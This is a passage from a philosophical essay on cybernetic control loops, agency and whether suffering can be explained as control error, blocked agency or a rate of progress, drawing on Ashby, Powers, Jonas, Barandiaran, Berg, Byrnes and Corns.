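A loop can control anything that it can sense and affect, including things of no importance to it. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, another founder of cybernetics, therefore used the term "essential variables" for those that an animal must keep within limits to survive. A man whose systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon die, while cutting his hair from four inches to one has little effect on him. Essential variables are also closely linked, so when a rat's pulse stops, its breathing stops and its temperature falls to that of the room.

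Blood sugar is one of Ashby's examples. When it falls too low, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, the liver turns its stores into glucose, and the animal gets hungry and eats. When it rises too high, the pancreas releases more insulin and the liver takes glucose out of the blood. Ashby calls any behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits, whether it happens inside or outside the body. A kitten that has never met a fire may paw at it or walk into it. An experienced cat settles at a comfortable distance, backs off when the fire flares up and moves closer when it dies down.

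This clearly distinguishes errors that matter to an animal from those that don't. But the definition is about survival and doesn't include feeling. The pupil narrows in bright light to protect the retina, usually without the person noticing. A body corrects many errors like this all day, including some that would kill it if left uncorrected.

### Holding still while a reflex pulls

If resistance is the correction of errors, a person who keeps hold of something painful looks like a counterexample, because their hand doesn't move. The engineer William Powers offered a way to handle such cases in perceptual control theory, which he developed from the 1950s onwards. As Carey and colleagues explain, the body has many control loops arranged in levels, and higher loops work by changing the references of lower ones. Someone talking in a noisy restaurant intends their friends to hear them. That intention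 sets how loud their own voice should sound to them, and the loop for loudness in turn sets references for breath and muscle. If the room suddenly goes quiet, their voice sounds louder than they intend, and they lower it.

Suppose a cook carries a hot pan past a small child. A low-level loop senses heat in the skin and moves the hand away. A higher loop compares the pan's position with its target, the counter. The higher loop could keep the hand on the pan in two ways.

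The higher loop could oppose the withdrawal. With the figures from the limited run, the heat loop has a reference of 0, senses 8 and pulls with its full strength of 3, which would lower the sensed heat to 5 if nothing interfered. But the higher loop makes the arm push back by 3, so the sensed heat stays at 8, the hand stays on the handle, and the two loops keep opposing each other.

Or it could raise the heat loop's reference from 0 to 8. The error in that loop is then 0, so the hand stays just as still, but the loop does not pull on it and nothing has to counteract the loop.

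An observer could not tell these arrangements apart, but only in the first does anything resist the heat. The first is the better model because the cook feels an urge to let go. If two loops pull the arm in opposite directions, opposing muscles should be tense at the same time, which can be tested without relying on the cook's report of pain. The test is not conclusive, because the nervous system might settle the conflict in the spinal cord, before any signal reaches the muscles. The arm would then be slack even though the loops were still opposed.

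Powers's model also makes it harder to say who is resisting. The heat loop opposes the burn, and the higher loop opposes the heat loop. The higher loop is closer to what we would usually call the cook's own decision. As with the self-inflicted pinch, whether the cook is resisting the pain depends on whether "the cook" means the part that decides or the whole person.

### Moving towards and moving away

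A loop with a reference of 0 and a sensed value of 8 moves away from 8 only because it is moving towards 0. The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier distinguish such loops, which reduce the distance to a goal, from loops that increase the distance from something unwanted. Changing the sign in the rule for the output is enough to turn the first kind into the second. If the reference of 0 is the value to avoid, and each step adds half of the current distance instead of removing it, a sensed value of 8 becomes 12, then 18, then 27.

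Only this second loop moves away in the strict sense. But if the sensed value starts exactly at the unwanted value, the error is 0 and the loop does nothing. And the further the sensed value gets from the unwanted one, the faster it moves away, whereas a hare stops running once it has left the fox behind. Real avoidance must therefore involve more than reversing the sign of the feedback. Carver and Scheier think an approaching loop often takes over, as when a teenager whose main aim is not to be like his parents ends up copying his friends.

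Approach and avoidance can look the same for a while. To tell them apart, we need to see what the system does after it passes the supposed goal. Ashby's cat moves away from a fierce fire but comes back to a weak one, so it is approaching a comfortable warmth. A cat that kept away from every fire, however cold it got, would be avoiding fire.

Thirst shows why this matters for suffering. A thirsty antelope walks towards water, and the loop that drives it has a target, the right amount of water in the blood. The antelope need not be fleeing anything. Yet severe thirst is a clear case of suffering, if the animal feels it at all. So either suffering does not require moving away in the strict sense, or "resistance" has to include moving towards something whose absence is unpleasant. A defender of the desire theory can add that the antelope is also averse to how thirst feels. That may well be true,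 but this aversion is additional to the loop that controls the water in its blood.

### Jonas's objection and the cybernetic reply

A thermostat together with its boiler behaves purposefully by the standard of the 1943 paper. A pendulum also returns to the centre when someone pushes it, but its behaviour is not purposeful by that standard, because all the energy in its swing comes from the push. Calling the thermostat an agent is a further step, which the philosopher Hans Jonas thought feedback could never justify.

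In a critique of cybernetics published in 1952, Jonas asks us to imagine a torpedo steered by a human pilot. The purpose belongs to the pilot, and the torpedo is an instrument. He then replaces the pilot with a device that senses the target and moves the rudder. Jonas sees no reason why the purpose should pass to the device or to the torpedo as a whole. In his view, it still belongs to the people who launched the torpedo. An animal acts out of need, because it has to keep taking in matter and energy to go on existing, and Jonas says that cybernetics has no concept of need. A thermostat, for example, isn't harmed when the boiler breaks down in January, although the people in the house get cold.

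One cybernetic reply is that nobody can identify the missing ingredient by observing what the systems do. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that no characteristic unique to organisms or to machines had yet appeared that made a difference in kind. Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, describe a car following a man to run him down, and ask what important difference it makes to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a mechanism is at the wheel. Jonas could agree with all of this. He thinks we know what need is from being alive ourselves, and that a purely physical description would leave it out even if the two cars moved in the same way.

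Ashby's concept of essential variables provides a better reply. A bird needs sugar in its blood in the sense that, without it, the other essential variables also leave their limits and the bird soon dies. This describes a stake in the outcome using only what an outside observer could discover. A robot that has to find its own charging point would have a similar stake. Jonas's defenders can answer that a robot with a flat battery stays intact until someone charges it, whereas a starved bird decays. This difference is real but not perfectly sharp, since tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss, can dry out almost completely and revive when wet.

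Another way to separate organisms from machines is by where the reference comes from. Carey and colleagues point out that the driver sets the speed for a cruise control, while living things have internal standards. But a bird did not choose its body temperature; natural selection fixed it, much as a manufacturer fixes the setting of a thermostat that has no dial. The bird differs from the thermostat in that it continues to exist only if it stays near that temperature.

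### Three conditions for being an agent

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde make this dependence part of their definition of agency. They quote Jonas's remark about metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal", but think we can explain this goal scientifically by how an organism is put together. On their view, a system is an agent only if it meets three conditions.

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, instead of depending on an observer to draw the line.
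- Asymmetry: the system regulates its exchanges with its surroundings in a way that the surroundings typically do not.
- Norms: it does so according to standards that arise from the system itself, so that it can succeed or fail by its own lights.

Barandiaran and colleagues disagree with Ashby about individuality. Ashby held that the line between organism and environment is partly a matter of convenience. When a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, we can count the arm as part of the man or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. Barandiaran and colleagues hold, in effect, that some of these lines don't depend on our choice. A living cell, for example, is a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other and would run down if isolated. The cell's reactions maintain its membrane, which in turn keeps the reactions going. The parts of a clock also hold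 together, but what counts as part of the clock depends on our interest in telling the time.

The asymmetry condition is harder to state. It can't be a matter of who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work and is still doing something. Nor can it depend on how the body and its surroundings affect each other moment by moment, since a man who dives off a cliff and a man who falls off it drop in much the same way. They write S for the state of the system and E for the state of its surroundings, and start with two equations that treat these alike:

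dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Both equations hold only under certain conditions, such as having solid ground underfoot. A third equation, Δq = H(S), describes how the system changes one of those conditions, q, in a way that depends on its own state. This equation applies only some of the time. The diver's muscles change the conditions under which he and the world interact by taking him off the ledge, but after that gravity determines how he moves.

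They test the conditions on several cases. A gas in a container meets none of them. A person with Parkinson's disease whose hand shakes is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor follows no norm. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual, and its temperature is being kept where it should be, but by the mother rather than the kitten. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

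Their list doesn't include a thermostat, but the conditions can be applied to one fairly clearly. A thermostat meets the asymmetry condition about as well as the gliding bird does, since it opens and closes a valve while the gas supplies the heat. It fails the individuality condition because it does nothing to produce or repair itself, and the norms condition because someone else sets its target temperature. A robot that found its own charging point would do better on norms, but would still fail on individuality unless it also maintained its own parts.

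A cyberneticist could object that this settles the question by definition. Barandiaran and colleagues argue for their conditions largely from how people use words such as "action", and people do hesitate to say that a thermostat acts. That is a good reason to reserve the word "agent" for systems that maintain themselves, but showing that only such systems can suffer would also require connecting self-maintenance with feeling. Corns, who uses the three conditions in her theory of suffering, tries to make such a connection.

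Being an agent in this sense is not enough for suffering. Few people think that bacteria suffer, and *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) applies the idea of purposeful systems to protocells, which are simpler still. An agent also doesn't have to be alive. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that a pattern of brain activity or a social habit might sustain itself in the required way, and *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk) argues that this approach can be used to show that some groups of people are autonomous agents. A football club might then be an agent without feeling anything.

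Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions also apply to reflexes. They hold that an agent acts as a whole, so what a local mechanism does in isolation is not the agent's action. When a circuit in the spinal cord withdraws an anaesthetised animal's paw, the withdrawal is not something the animal does, even though the circuit is part of the animal. Likewise, the pull of the cook's reflex is not the cook's own resistance unless the rest of the cook is involved, for instance by feeling the urge and having to work against it.

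Under their full definition, a system is an agent only in relation to a particular exchange with its surroundings. The kitten is not an agent while its mother is warming it, but it is one when it crawls towards her. Similarly, a patient on an operating table is not the agent of the operation, even if it does him good. If the anaesthetic has failed and he cannot move, he may be in agony. Suffering therefore cannot require an agent that is regulating the thing that hurts. At most it requires a being that regulates some of its exchanges with its surroundings, or that would regulate the painful one if it could.

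## Control error as the source of felt badness

People regulate many things without feeling it, such as their breathing during sleep. Anyone who explains suffering in terms of control therefore has to say which quantity in a control loop makes an experience feel bad. Theorists have proposed the size of the error, how slowly it shrinks, and a rise in free energy. If one of these proposals is right, a scientist could in principle measure how bad an experience is without asking the person who has it.

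### The size of the error

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, describes the brain in *Values, Valence, and Alignment* as a loose hierarchy of mechanisms that each keep something steady and use valence as their feedback signal. Worley thinks that what we call our values is the experience of the brain combining these signals. He had earlier described this in terms of prediction error, which is confusing when the prediction can't change. A forecaster who sees sunshine gives up the prediction of rain, but a body that "predicts" a temperature of 37°C shivers until it gets there. The body's "prediction" is a set point, or reference value.

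*The Mind in the Wheel*, by the bloggers who write as Slime Mold Time Mold, gives a more detailed version, starting from thirst. The brain monitors how concentrated the blood is, and the reference value in humans is about 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram. Drinking returns the concentration to that range and reduces thirst to zero. In a working control loop, the error is the quantity that goes to zero, so thirst must be the error. By the same reasoning, pain is the error in a loop that limits damage to the body, and fear is the error in a loop that limits danger.

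Happiness is different, because nobody acts to reduce it to zero. Slime Mold Time Mold think that it comes from correcting errors and that large or sudden corrections produce more of it. Someone who comes in from a long, cold walk to a fire, dry socks and dinner corrects several large errors at once. On this view, how bad people feel depends on the size of their errors, and how happy they are depends on how fast they have been correcting them, so a person can be in pain and happy at the same time.

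The argument from thirst doesn't show that thirst is the error, because thirst could instead be one of the error's effects. Anything the error causes, such as daydreams about lemonade, will also vanish when the error does.

The theory also needs adjusting for loops that avoid something, which have what Higgins (1998) calls a negative reference value. For a walker avoiding a wasps' nest, the nest is the reference and the error is her distance from it, which is zero when she is standing on it. If pain works like this, it is worst when the error is zero.

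Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, a symposium paper, identifies valence with "goal-relative prediction error". Berg starts from learning. A rat in a maze has to register whether the turn it took brought it closer to the food, or it will never get better at finding it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that studies learning from rewards, the usual measure is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

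Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the future reward the system predicted in its previous situation, V(s′) is what it predicts in the new one, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. δ is positive when the outcome is better than predicted.

Berg adds that badness depends on the goal rather than on surprise. An agent that expects a large penalty and gets it is hardly surprised, but is still in a bad state. This is true to experience, but it doesn't fit the formula. If the agent expected a penalty of 10, receives it and expects nothing more afterwards, then δ = −10 + 0 − (−10) = 0. To count the penalty as bad, Berg has to measure the distance from the goal instead of from the expectation, which is an ordinary control error. But this error doesn't drive learning here, because an agent whose expectations come true has nothing to correct in them, and Berg's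 whole case is that feeling is the signal behind learning.

The best evidence for a link between error and feeling is that the same stimulus can feel good or bad depending on what the body needs. Berg, citing research by the neuroscientist A. D. Craig, writes that cool water is pleasant to someone who is overheated and unpleasant to someone who is chilled. The water reduces an error in the first case and adds to one in the second.

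### How fast the error is shrinking

The cool water example leaves unclear whether the overheated bather enjoys being closer to the right temperature or getting closer to it. Carver and Scheier argued in 1990 that feeling depends on the rate of progress toward a goal. In their model, one loop acts to reduce the distance to the goal, and a second compares how fast that distance is shrinking with a reference rate. Progress slower than the reference rate feels bad, and faster progress feels good. *How Positive Affect Modulates Proactive Control* explains Carver's idea of "coasting", in which people put in less effort because a good feeling signals that progress is better than necessary.

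Suppose two marathon runners pass the five-mile mark after an hour. One had hoped to average six miles an hour and the other four. They have the same distance left and are running at the same speed, but the first is probably discouraged and the second pleased.

There is also an evolutionary reason to expect brains to track rates. *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability* (Sennesh and Ramstead, 2025) bases a model of affect on taxis, an animal's movement up or down a gradient. A worm with a single sensor cannot tell which way food lies from the strength of a smell alone, so it has to move and compare the smell now with the smell a moment ago.

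The two runs of the control loop from the discussion of feedback show how far the theories differ. Both start with an error of 8, and in one of them the output cannot exceed 3. With a reference rate of 2 per step, the shortfall at each step is

shortfall = 2 − (previous error − current error)

On the size theory, the error is the badness. On the rate theory, the shortfall is the badness, and a negative shortfall feels good.

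| Step | Error, no limit | Shortfall, no limit | Error, limit of 3 | Shortfall, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 5 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

After one step, both runs are still bad according to the size theory but already good according to the rate theory. Someone whose kidney stone pain halves in ten minutes will recognise both descriptions, because they feel great relief while still in pain. This is some reason to think the two theories describe different feelings.

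As the unlimited run's error approaches zero, little is left to remove, so its progress approaches zero and its shortfall approaches 2. A system that has reached its goal would then feel as bad as one that is stuck. To avoid this, the reference rate must fall as the goal gets nearer, and Carver and Scheier allow such standards to change. If the required progress is half of the error at the start of each step, the unlimited run has a shortfall of 0 throughout, while the limited run has shortfalls of 1, 2.5 and 2.5. This result is more sensible, but only because the size of the error now determines the reference rate.

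### A steady pain that nobody expects to ease

Suppose a woman has had the same ache in her lower back for six years, and neither she nor her doctors expect it to improve. The error stays at 5, so it shrinks by 0 each day. If the reference rate is the rate she expects, it is also 0, so there is no shortfall and the ache should not feel bad, but it does.

Versions of the theory that refer to expectations have the most trouble here. *Mastering uncertainty*, a paper about the enjoyment of video games, presents the view that people feel good when they reduce error faster than expected. That may be a good account of games, where players who make no progress usually stop playing, but the woman cannot quit her back pain as a player can quit a game.

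Carver's version does better because it compares her actual progress with the progress she needs, not the progress she expects. If she needs relief at a rate of 2 and gets none, the shortfall is 2. But something has to make that rate necessary. If it is necessary because she wants the ache to stop, the explanation comes from the desire theory. And if the required rate is always 2, then on this version a steady agony of 50 is no worse than a steady ache of 5.

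Perhaps chronic back pain feels bad because it interferes with everything else a person is trying to do. *Self Regulation and Chronic Pain* cites a study of chronically ill patients by Kuijer and de Ridder, in which a gap between how important patients' goals were and how attainable they seemed was associated with lower well-being. Such a gap could explain much of what is awful about chronic pain. But the study concerns well-being in general, and a person's back presumably also hurts when they have no plans for the pain to disrupt.

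A brief pain raises the same difficulty without the complications of long illness. Fulkerson and Cohen, in *The Agony of Reason*, imagine a vaccination for which the patient must keep still for two minutes with a needle in a vein, and must start again after moving too much. They use the case to show that pain still motivates us to escape it after we have decided to put up with it. The case also counts against the rate theory, because the two minutes can pass exactly as the patient expected and hurt the whole time.

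Expecting relief doesn't seem to make people harder to please, either. Berg describes an experiment by Bingel and colleagues in which participants received the same heat and the same dose of an opioid painkiller throughout. The drug's benefit doubled when they expected it to help, and disappeared when they expected it to do harm or fail. If hope had only raised the rate of improvement they expected, the hopeful participants should have felt let down. A defender of the rate theory can say that hope also produced more relief, and brain scans in another study cited by Berg did show that placebos release the body's own opioids. The experiment is therefore compatible with the rate theory but doesn't support it.

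### Free energy and confidence

Free energy, in the sense used here, measures how badly an organism's model of the world accounts for what it senses. It has two parts:

F = −ln p(o) + D

The first part is surprise. If the model assigned the sensory input o a probability p(o) of one half, the surprise is about 0.69, and if it assigned one in a hundred, the surprise is about 4.61. The second part, D, is never negative and measures how far the organism's guess about the cause of the input is from the best guess its model allows. A man who hears footsteps in his flat at night is surprised. If he decides they are a burglar's, although everything he knows suggests that his daughter has come home early, D is large too.

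According to Berg's summary, Joffily and Coricelli (2013) identified valence with the rate at which free energy falls, so falling free energy feels good and rising free energy feels bad. In this theory, a set point is an expectation that the organism cannot give up, such as the body's "expectation" of a normal temperature.

In the simplest case, the organism makes the best guess it can and its expectation is a bell curve with a variance of 1. Free energy is then half the square of the error plus a constant. Without the constant, free energy in the unlimited run is 32, 8, 2, 0.5, so the organism feels good at every step. In the limited run it is 32, 12.5, 12.5, 12.5, so the organism feels good once and neutral from then on. Being stuck is therefore never bad on this theory, and the woman's ache is neutral even if she needs relief, because the theory has no required rate for her to fall short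 of.

Casper Hesp and colleagues instead tie valence to an organism's confidence in its own way of acting. When its actions work out worse than it expected, its confidence falls, and that feels bad. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics*, which draws on their work, connects a bad feeling with error that falls more slowly than expected, and suggests that the same may happen when an agent cannot reduce the error at all. That would explain why the ache feels bad. But if only a fall in confidence feels bad, the woman's ache should no longer feel bad, because her confidence fell years ago. If low confidence feels bad for as long as it lasts, it is unclear why a stronger ache should feel worse than a weaker one to someone equally helpless against both. The vaccination patient is in pain even though she is doing exactly what she planned and is sure it will work.

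Of these theories, only the one about confidence makes badness depend on action. The size theory requires only a sensed value and a reference value. If someone cuts the connection to the output, the error stays at 8 and nothing opposes it, but the state is still bad under this theory. It is also bad under the rate theory, since the shortfall is 2. So even if felt badness is an error, suffering may not require anything that corrects it. Having a reference value is not itself a kind of resistance, since a thermometer with a red line painted on it has one and doesn't resist anything.

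### Byrnes's criticisms of the set-point model

In *Re SMTM*, Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, criticises Slime Mold Time Mold's account. He agrees that the brain is full of feedback, but doubts that much of it consists of a set point, a comparator (which subtracts one value from another) and an error signal. His example is a well-studied group of neurons in the hypothalamus that help to produce hunger. A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, while hormones from the full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. Their output affects how well the animal tolerates pain, how much heat its body makes and how attractive it finds food, among other things. This is feedback, but it is hard to identify where the brain subtracts a sensed value from a target.

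A defender could say that the neurons work as if they had a set point, at the level where excitation and inhibition balance. That may be enough to predict when the animal will eat, but not to show that the unpleasantness of hunger is the error, because an animal can't feel an error that exists only in our description of it.

Byrnes also denies that people generally act to reduce their bad emotions, since angry people look for more reasons to be angry and anxious people go over everything that might go wrong. Slime Mold Time Mold could answer that anger is a control error about how others treat us, and that brooding on an insult prepares a person to put it right. This is plausible for some anger, but less plausible for sad people who look for reasons to be sadder.

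Pleasure doesn't fit the theory well either. Emptying a full bladder corrects an error, but enjoying a beautiful view does so only if we say the person had a shortage of beautiful views. Byrnes thinks the theory is close to a tautology if we can always invent a shortage afterwards. He prefers to describe pleasure as a brain signal that something good is happening, and correcting an imbalance is one important case of this.

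His own account of a full bladder is more useful for understanding unpleasantness. He thinks one mechanism sends out several signals:

- a sensory signal, which makes the person aware of the feeling;
- a motivational signal, which makes the feeling unpleasant and its relief pleasant;
- a signal that keeps attention on the feeling;
- direct signals to the body, which the person doesn't control.

Displeasure and attention can work against each other. Worrying is unpleasant, which should discourage it, but an anxious person's attention keeps returning to the worry. If Byrnes is right, the fullness of the bladder is an input and displeasure is one of several outputs, so something could block the displeasure without changing the fullness or the person's awareness of it. The theory that felt badness is the size of the control error cannot account for this unless it identifies badness with the motivational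 signal alone, and that signal is not the difference between two values.

People also act to prevent errors before they occur. Byrnes sometimes skips a drink while his bladder is comfortable so that he won't need the toilet later. He thinks that bodily mechanisms of this kind contribute to a reward signal, and that the brain uses this signal to learn which plans are worth carrying out.

### Errors that nobody feels

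Slime Mold Time Mold describe an old thermostat with a metal coil as its temperature sensor. If someone ties a string around the coil so that it always reads 60°F, and the set point is 72°F, the thermostat will run the furnace as hard as it can until the coil comes free or something breaks. The size theory implies that this large error, which the furnace can't reduce, feels very bad. Nobody thinks the thermostat is in agony, and Byrnes wonders whether Slime Mold Time Mold would give moral consideration to such a device.

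Berg answers that a thermostat evaluates the temperature but does not learn, because its designer fixed its responses in advance. But some thermostats do learn things, such as when a household usually gets up. Berg accepts that even a simple learning program has a minimal kind of consciousness, and concludes that training today's AI systems already produces experience on a large scale. Those who find this hard to believe will take it as a reason to doubt the theory. Requiring learning may also exclude too much, since a man dying of burns may have nothing left to learn from his pain, and it seems unlikely that he hurts less as a result.

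The rate theory doesn't imply that an ordinary thermostat feels bad, because an ordinary thermostat has no second loop. But an engineer could add a cheap circuit that checks whether the room is warming fast enough and turns on a light if it isn't. It is hard to believe that the thermostat would then feel bad.

Slime Mold Time Mold count an error as an emotion only if it drives outward behaviour and is in conscious awareness. These conditions allow for errors that the body corrects without the person feeling them, such as those in the amount of copper in the blood. But an error can drive behaviour and still not be felt. People standing in a queue sway slightly and correct their balance with their leg muscles without noticing. So felt errors differ from unfelt ones mainly in awareness, which the theory does not explain.

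Breathing suggests that whether a control error feels bad may depend on whether the body can correct it. The body adjusts breathing to keep carbon dioxide in the blood within limits, and we usually don't notice. If you hold your breath for long enough, the rise in carbon dioxide becomes unbearable. Mark Solms, in Berg's summary, holds that consciousness arises when automatic correction fails and the organism needs feeling to guide what it does. The size of the error may also matter, since it grows while you hold your breath. But on Solms's view, an error of any size could go unfelt as long as the body was correcting it automatically.

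### Adding a constant to every reward

An animal may register how well things are going, and act to improve them, without anything being bad for it. Reinforcement learning makes this precise. Consider an agent that goes on acting indefinitely and chooses the policy (the rule for what to do in each situation) with the highest expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Adding a constant c to every reward raises the total for every policy by the same amount:

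c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

If the discount factor γ is 0.9, adding 10 to every reward raises every discounted total by 100, so the best policy stays the same. Suppose a lizard gets −6 for each moment on a hot rock and −1 for each moment in the shade. Adding 10 turns these into 4 and 9. The lizard leaves the rock just as promptly, but all its rewards are now positive. Nobody could tell from its movements alone whether the rock is bad or merely less good than the shade.

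An essay on the website Reducing Suffering discusses the same puzzle and cites a demonstration by Tomasik (2014) for simple agents with a fixed lifespan. But if an agent can end its own run, adding a constant to every reward can change its best choice. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an agent that gets −1 per step forever has a total of −10, so it does better to stop and get 0. Adding 2 to each reward raises the total to 10, so it does better to continue.

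The essay applies the puzzle to headaches. We could score a severe headache as −6, a mild one as −2, no headache as −1 and pleasant music as 0. We could also score them as 1042, 1046, 1047 and 1048, which keeps the same order and gaps but makes every score positive instead of zero or negative. The essay also quotes Len Schubert, who imagines an engineer raising the values of all a robot's feelings until none is negative. If the robot still yelled for help when it was injured, Schubert thinks, the pain would apparently still be there. So the sign a programmer gives a reward probably isn't what makes a state feel good or bad.

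Berg's formula is immune to this. Once the agent's expectations have caught up with the new rewards, V(s) and V(s′) are both higher by c / (1 − γ), and the changes in δ cancel out:

c + γc / (1 − γ) − c / (1 − γ) = 0

A negative δ therefore stays negative whatever constant we add, so its zero is meaningful. But δ is also zero when the agent fully expects a penalty, so it misses a steady pain like the woman's ache. The level of reward can stay low throughout such a pain, but its zero is arbitrary.

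A control error has a meaningful zero and persists when pain is steady. Its disadvantage is that no state can be better than zero error. The essay considers a similar idea from Buddhism, that any craving to change one's state is suffering. It objects that people seem to distinguish severe pain from intense pleasure as opposites, rather than as more and less of the same thing, and that someone who is content without music is not suffering from the lack of it.

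The essay itself suggests two other ways to set the scale's zero point. First, brains may have separate systems for reward and punishment. Neurons in a single system would have to fire fairly fast even in ordinary moments to leave room to slow down for pain, whereas two systems could save energy by both staying quiet most of the time. Second, a bad state may be one that isn't good enough, so something has to change, while a good state may be one where carrying on is fine. A dental patient seems to be an exception, because they plan to keep still even though the experience is unpleasant. The essay replies that the patient may be suppressing a persistent wish to be out of that state.

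That reply brings back resistance, because the wish would be what makes the state bad rather than just less good. But the wish has to be more than a preference for something better, since a person who gets up from a comfortable chair to put on music has that preference even though sitting there wasn't bad.

### Artificial alarms in place of unpleasant pain

If felt badness were simply an error signal that reaches awareness, an artificial signal should be able to replace it. People whose injuries don't feel bad to them provide a test. Fulkerson and Cohen, relying on reports by Brand and Yancey (1993) and Auvray and colleagues (2010), write that people with pain asymbolia or severe leprosy tend to ignore substitute signals of harm, such as ringing bells and flashing lights, unless the signals are intense enough to cause suffering. Even then, people are strongly motivated to shut off or remove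 the alarm, but not to avoid the harm it warns of.

Fulkerson and Cohen describe these leprosy patients as incapable of physical suffering, which can't be quite right if a strong enough alarm makes them suffer. Leprosy destroys nerves in the skin, so a patient may feel nothing when gripping a hot pan and still find a loud noise painful. The comparison is therefore between a warning that feels bad and one that doesn't, in people who understand both.

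A person can learn from a warning bell that their hand is in danger without feeling anything unpleasant, so being aware of an error, even an important one in one's own body, is not enough for unpleasantness. A theorist who equates badness with the size of the error can reply that the bell only indicates the error, as a speedometer indicates a car's speed, and that the error has to belong to a loop that acts on it, as in cruise control. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the badness depend on what the signal does, which brings the theory close to the view that unpleasantness is an urge or a command.

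Signals can motivate people without being unpleasant. The same patients presumably stop at red traffic lights. A plausible reading is that when a signal isn't unpleasant, people have to choose dozens of times a day between heeding it and doing something else they want to do, and they often ignore it.

Control theory explains the attacks on the alarm rather well. A control system acts on what it senses, whether or not that matches the world. If you hold a lighter under a thermostat's coil, the furnace will shut off even in a freezing house. Similarly, a person who pulls off a painful alarm removes the bad signal but leaves the danger. Barlassina and Hayward would expect this too, because they think an unpleasant experience is a command to have less of that experience. Martínez, who thinks the command is about the body, could say that the alarm hurts in the ear or wherever the person feels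 it, and that switching it off protects that part.

### What would make it an identity

In some experiments, feeling varies with prediction error. Berg cites a model in which people's moment-to-moment happiness follows their recent expectations of reward and the errors in those expectations. Researchers replicated this result in more than 18,000 participants. *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* describes a more direct test, in which a program raised or lowered the player's prediction errors after each mood rating. The adjustments were designed to push mood towards the top of the scale in the first and third blocks of the task and towards the bottom in the second. If mood changes as intended, prediction errors influence mood rather than merely accompany it. But they could influence a feeling without being that feeling.

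Berg argues that evaluation in a learning system and felt valence are the same thing, and compares them to heat and the motion of molecules. People could once have insisted that heat and molecular motion were two things that always occurred together. According to Berg, they stopped because a second property no longer explained anything. Evaluation and felt valence are both positive or negative, vary in degree and depend on goals, and Berg thinks they also play the same causal role. Berg concludes that we should assume they are one thing until someone shows otherwise.

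But too many things have this structure. The difference between a shop's monthly takings and its target is positive or negative, varies in size and depends on a goal, and the owner may learn from it. Berg's point that learning requires a sign doesn't help much, because the signs used to train a neural network determine whether each connection's strength is raised or lowered. A single error may require raising one and lowering another, and neither direction is better for the network.

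Kripke's point about pain also weakens the comparison. Scientists could set aside the feeling of warmth as an effect of heat on us, but with pain the feeling is what we want to identify.

A convincing case that feelings are control errors would have to specify in advance which error each feeling is. Otherwise, whenever a feeling and an error don't match, a defender can attribute the feeling to another control loop. For example, some dopamine neurons fire in proportion to δ, yet removing dopamine takes away an animal's wanting and leaves the signs of its liking largely intact. Berg answers that liking depends on a different evaluation, but admits that whether this evaluation is relative to a goal is an open question. If it isn't, some felt pleasure is not a goal-relative error.

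Once the theory specifies which control error is the felt badness, the feeling should change when, and only when, that error changes, even if the sensation, the person's attention and the urge to act all stay the same. The theory would also have to account for steady pain and explain why people don't feel the error in blood copper. Berg suggests testing the theory by reversing the representations in a system that encode whether an evaluation is positive or negative. The system should then start to move away from good performance and report feeling good where it used to report feeling bad. If only its behavior or only its reports changed, that would count against the claim that the feeling is the error.

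Berg has AI systems in mind, because researchers can alter their internal states directly. But a language model learned to talk about feelings from text that people wrote, so its reports are weak evidence that it feels anything. Human reports are better evidence, but nobody yet knows how to reverse a single evaluation in a human brain without changing anything else.

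## Suffering as blocked or disrupted agency

Some philosophers think suffering requires an agent because it consists in agency being blocked or disrupted. They therefore give more weight to failed resistance than to resistance itself.

In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), Arthur Schopenhauer calls it suffering when an obstacle comes between the will and its goal, and satisfaction or happiness when the will reaches it. By "will" he means a blind striving that he takes to be the inner nature of everything, from people to falling stones, and he is prepared to apply these terms even to things without consciousness. He also thinks that reaching one goal only sets the will striving for another, so suffering never stops for long.

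An obstacle isn't enough for suffering, however. A climber who has failed three times on the same overhang may still be enjoying herself. Boredom is also a problem for the definition. Schopenhauer himself describes life as swinging between pain and boredom, yet a bored person seems to have no goal to obstruct.

In a lecture to psychiatrists, discussed in Corns's *Pain and Suffering* (2024), the French philosopher Paul Ricœur proposed as a working hypothesis that suffering "consists in the diminution of our power of acting". A power can shrink when nobody is using it. If a pianist's hands stiffen during a month when she has no wish to play, nothing is obstructing her will, but she can do less than before.

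Ricœur also took suffering to be an unpleasant experience, and Corns finds it unclear how this fits with his claim about agency. Perhaps he thought that feeling bad always weakens agency, or perhaps he meant that suffering is the experience of growing weaker. Corns keeps only the claim about agency. She thinks Ricœur should also have used it to distinguish suffering from pain, by saying that a pain amounts to suffering when it reduces a person's power to act. She would add that the reduction must be significant, which rules out a knock on the elbow. Ricœur instead distinguished the two by saying that we feel pain in the body but not suffering. However, we feel a raging toothache in the body, and it is plainly suffering.

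### Corns's theory

Corns's own thesis, as Brady quotes it, is that one suffers "when and only when their agency is significantly disrupted". Following Barandiaran and colleagues, she takes an agent to be an individual that acts on its surroundings according to its own norms. She thinks a person is an agent in many ways at once. The same woman may be a living body, an employee, a mother, a friend and a Celtic fan, and each of these "agentive forms" has its own capacities and its own norms for using them.

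Disruption can come from the agent's capacities, the surroundings or the norms. For example, a violinist might lose feeling in two fingers, the only orchestra within reach might close, or she might be unable to meet a new standard of playing.

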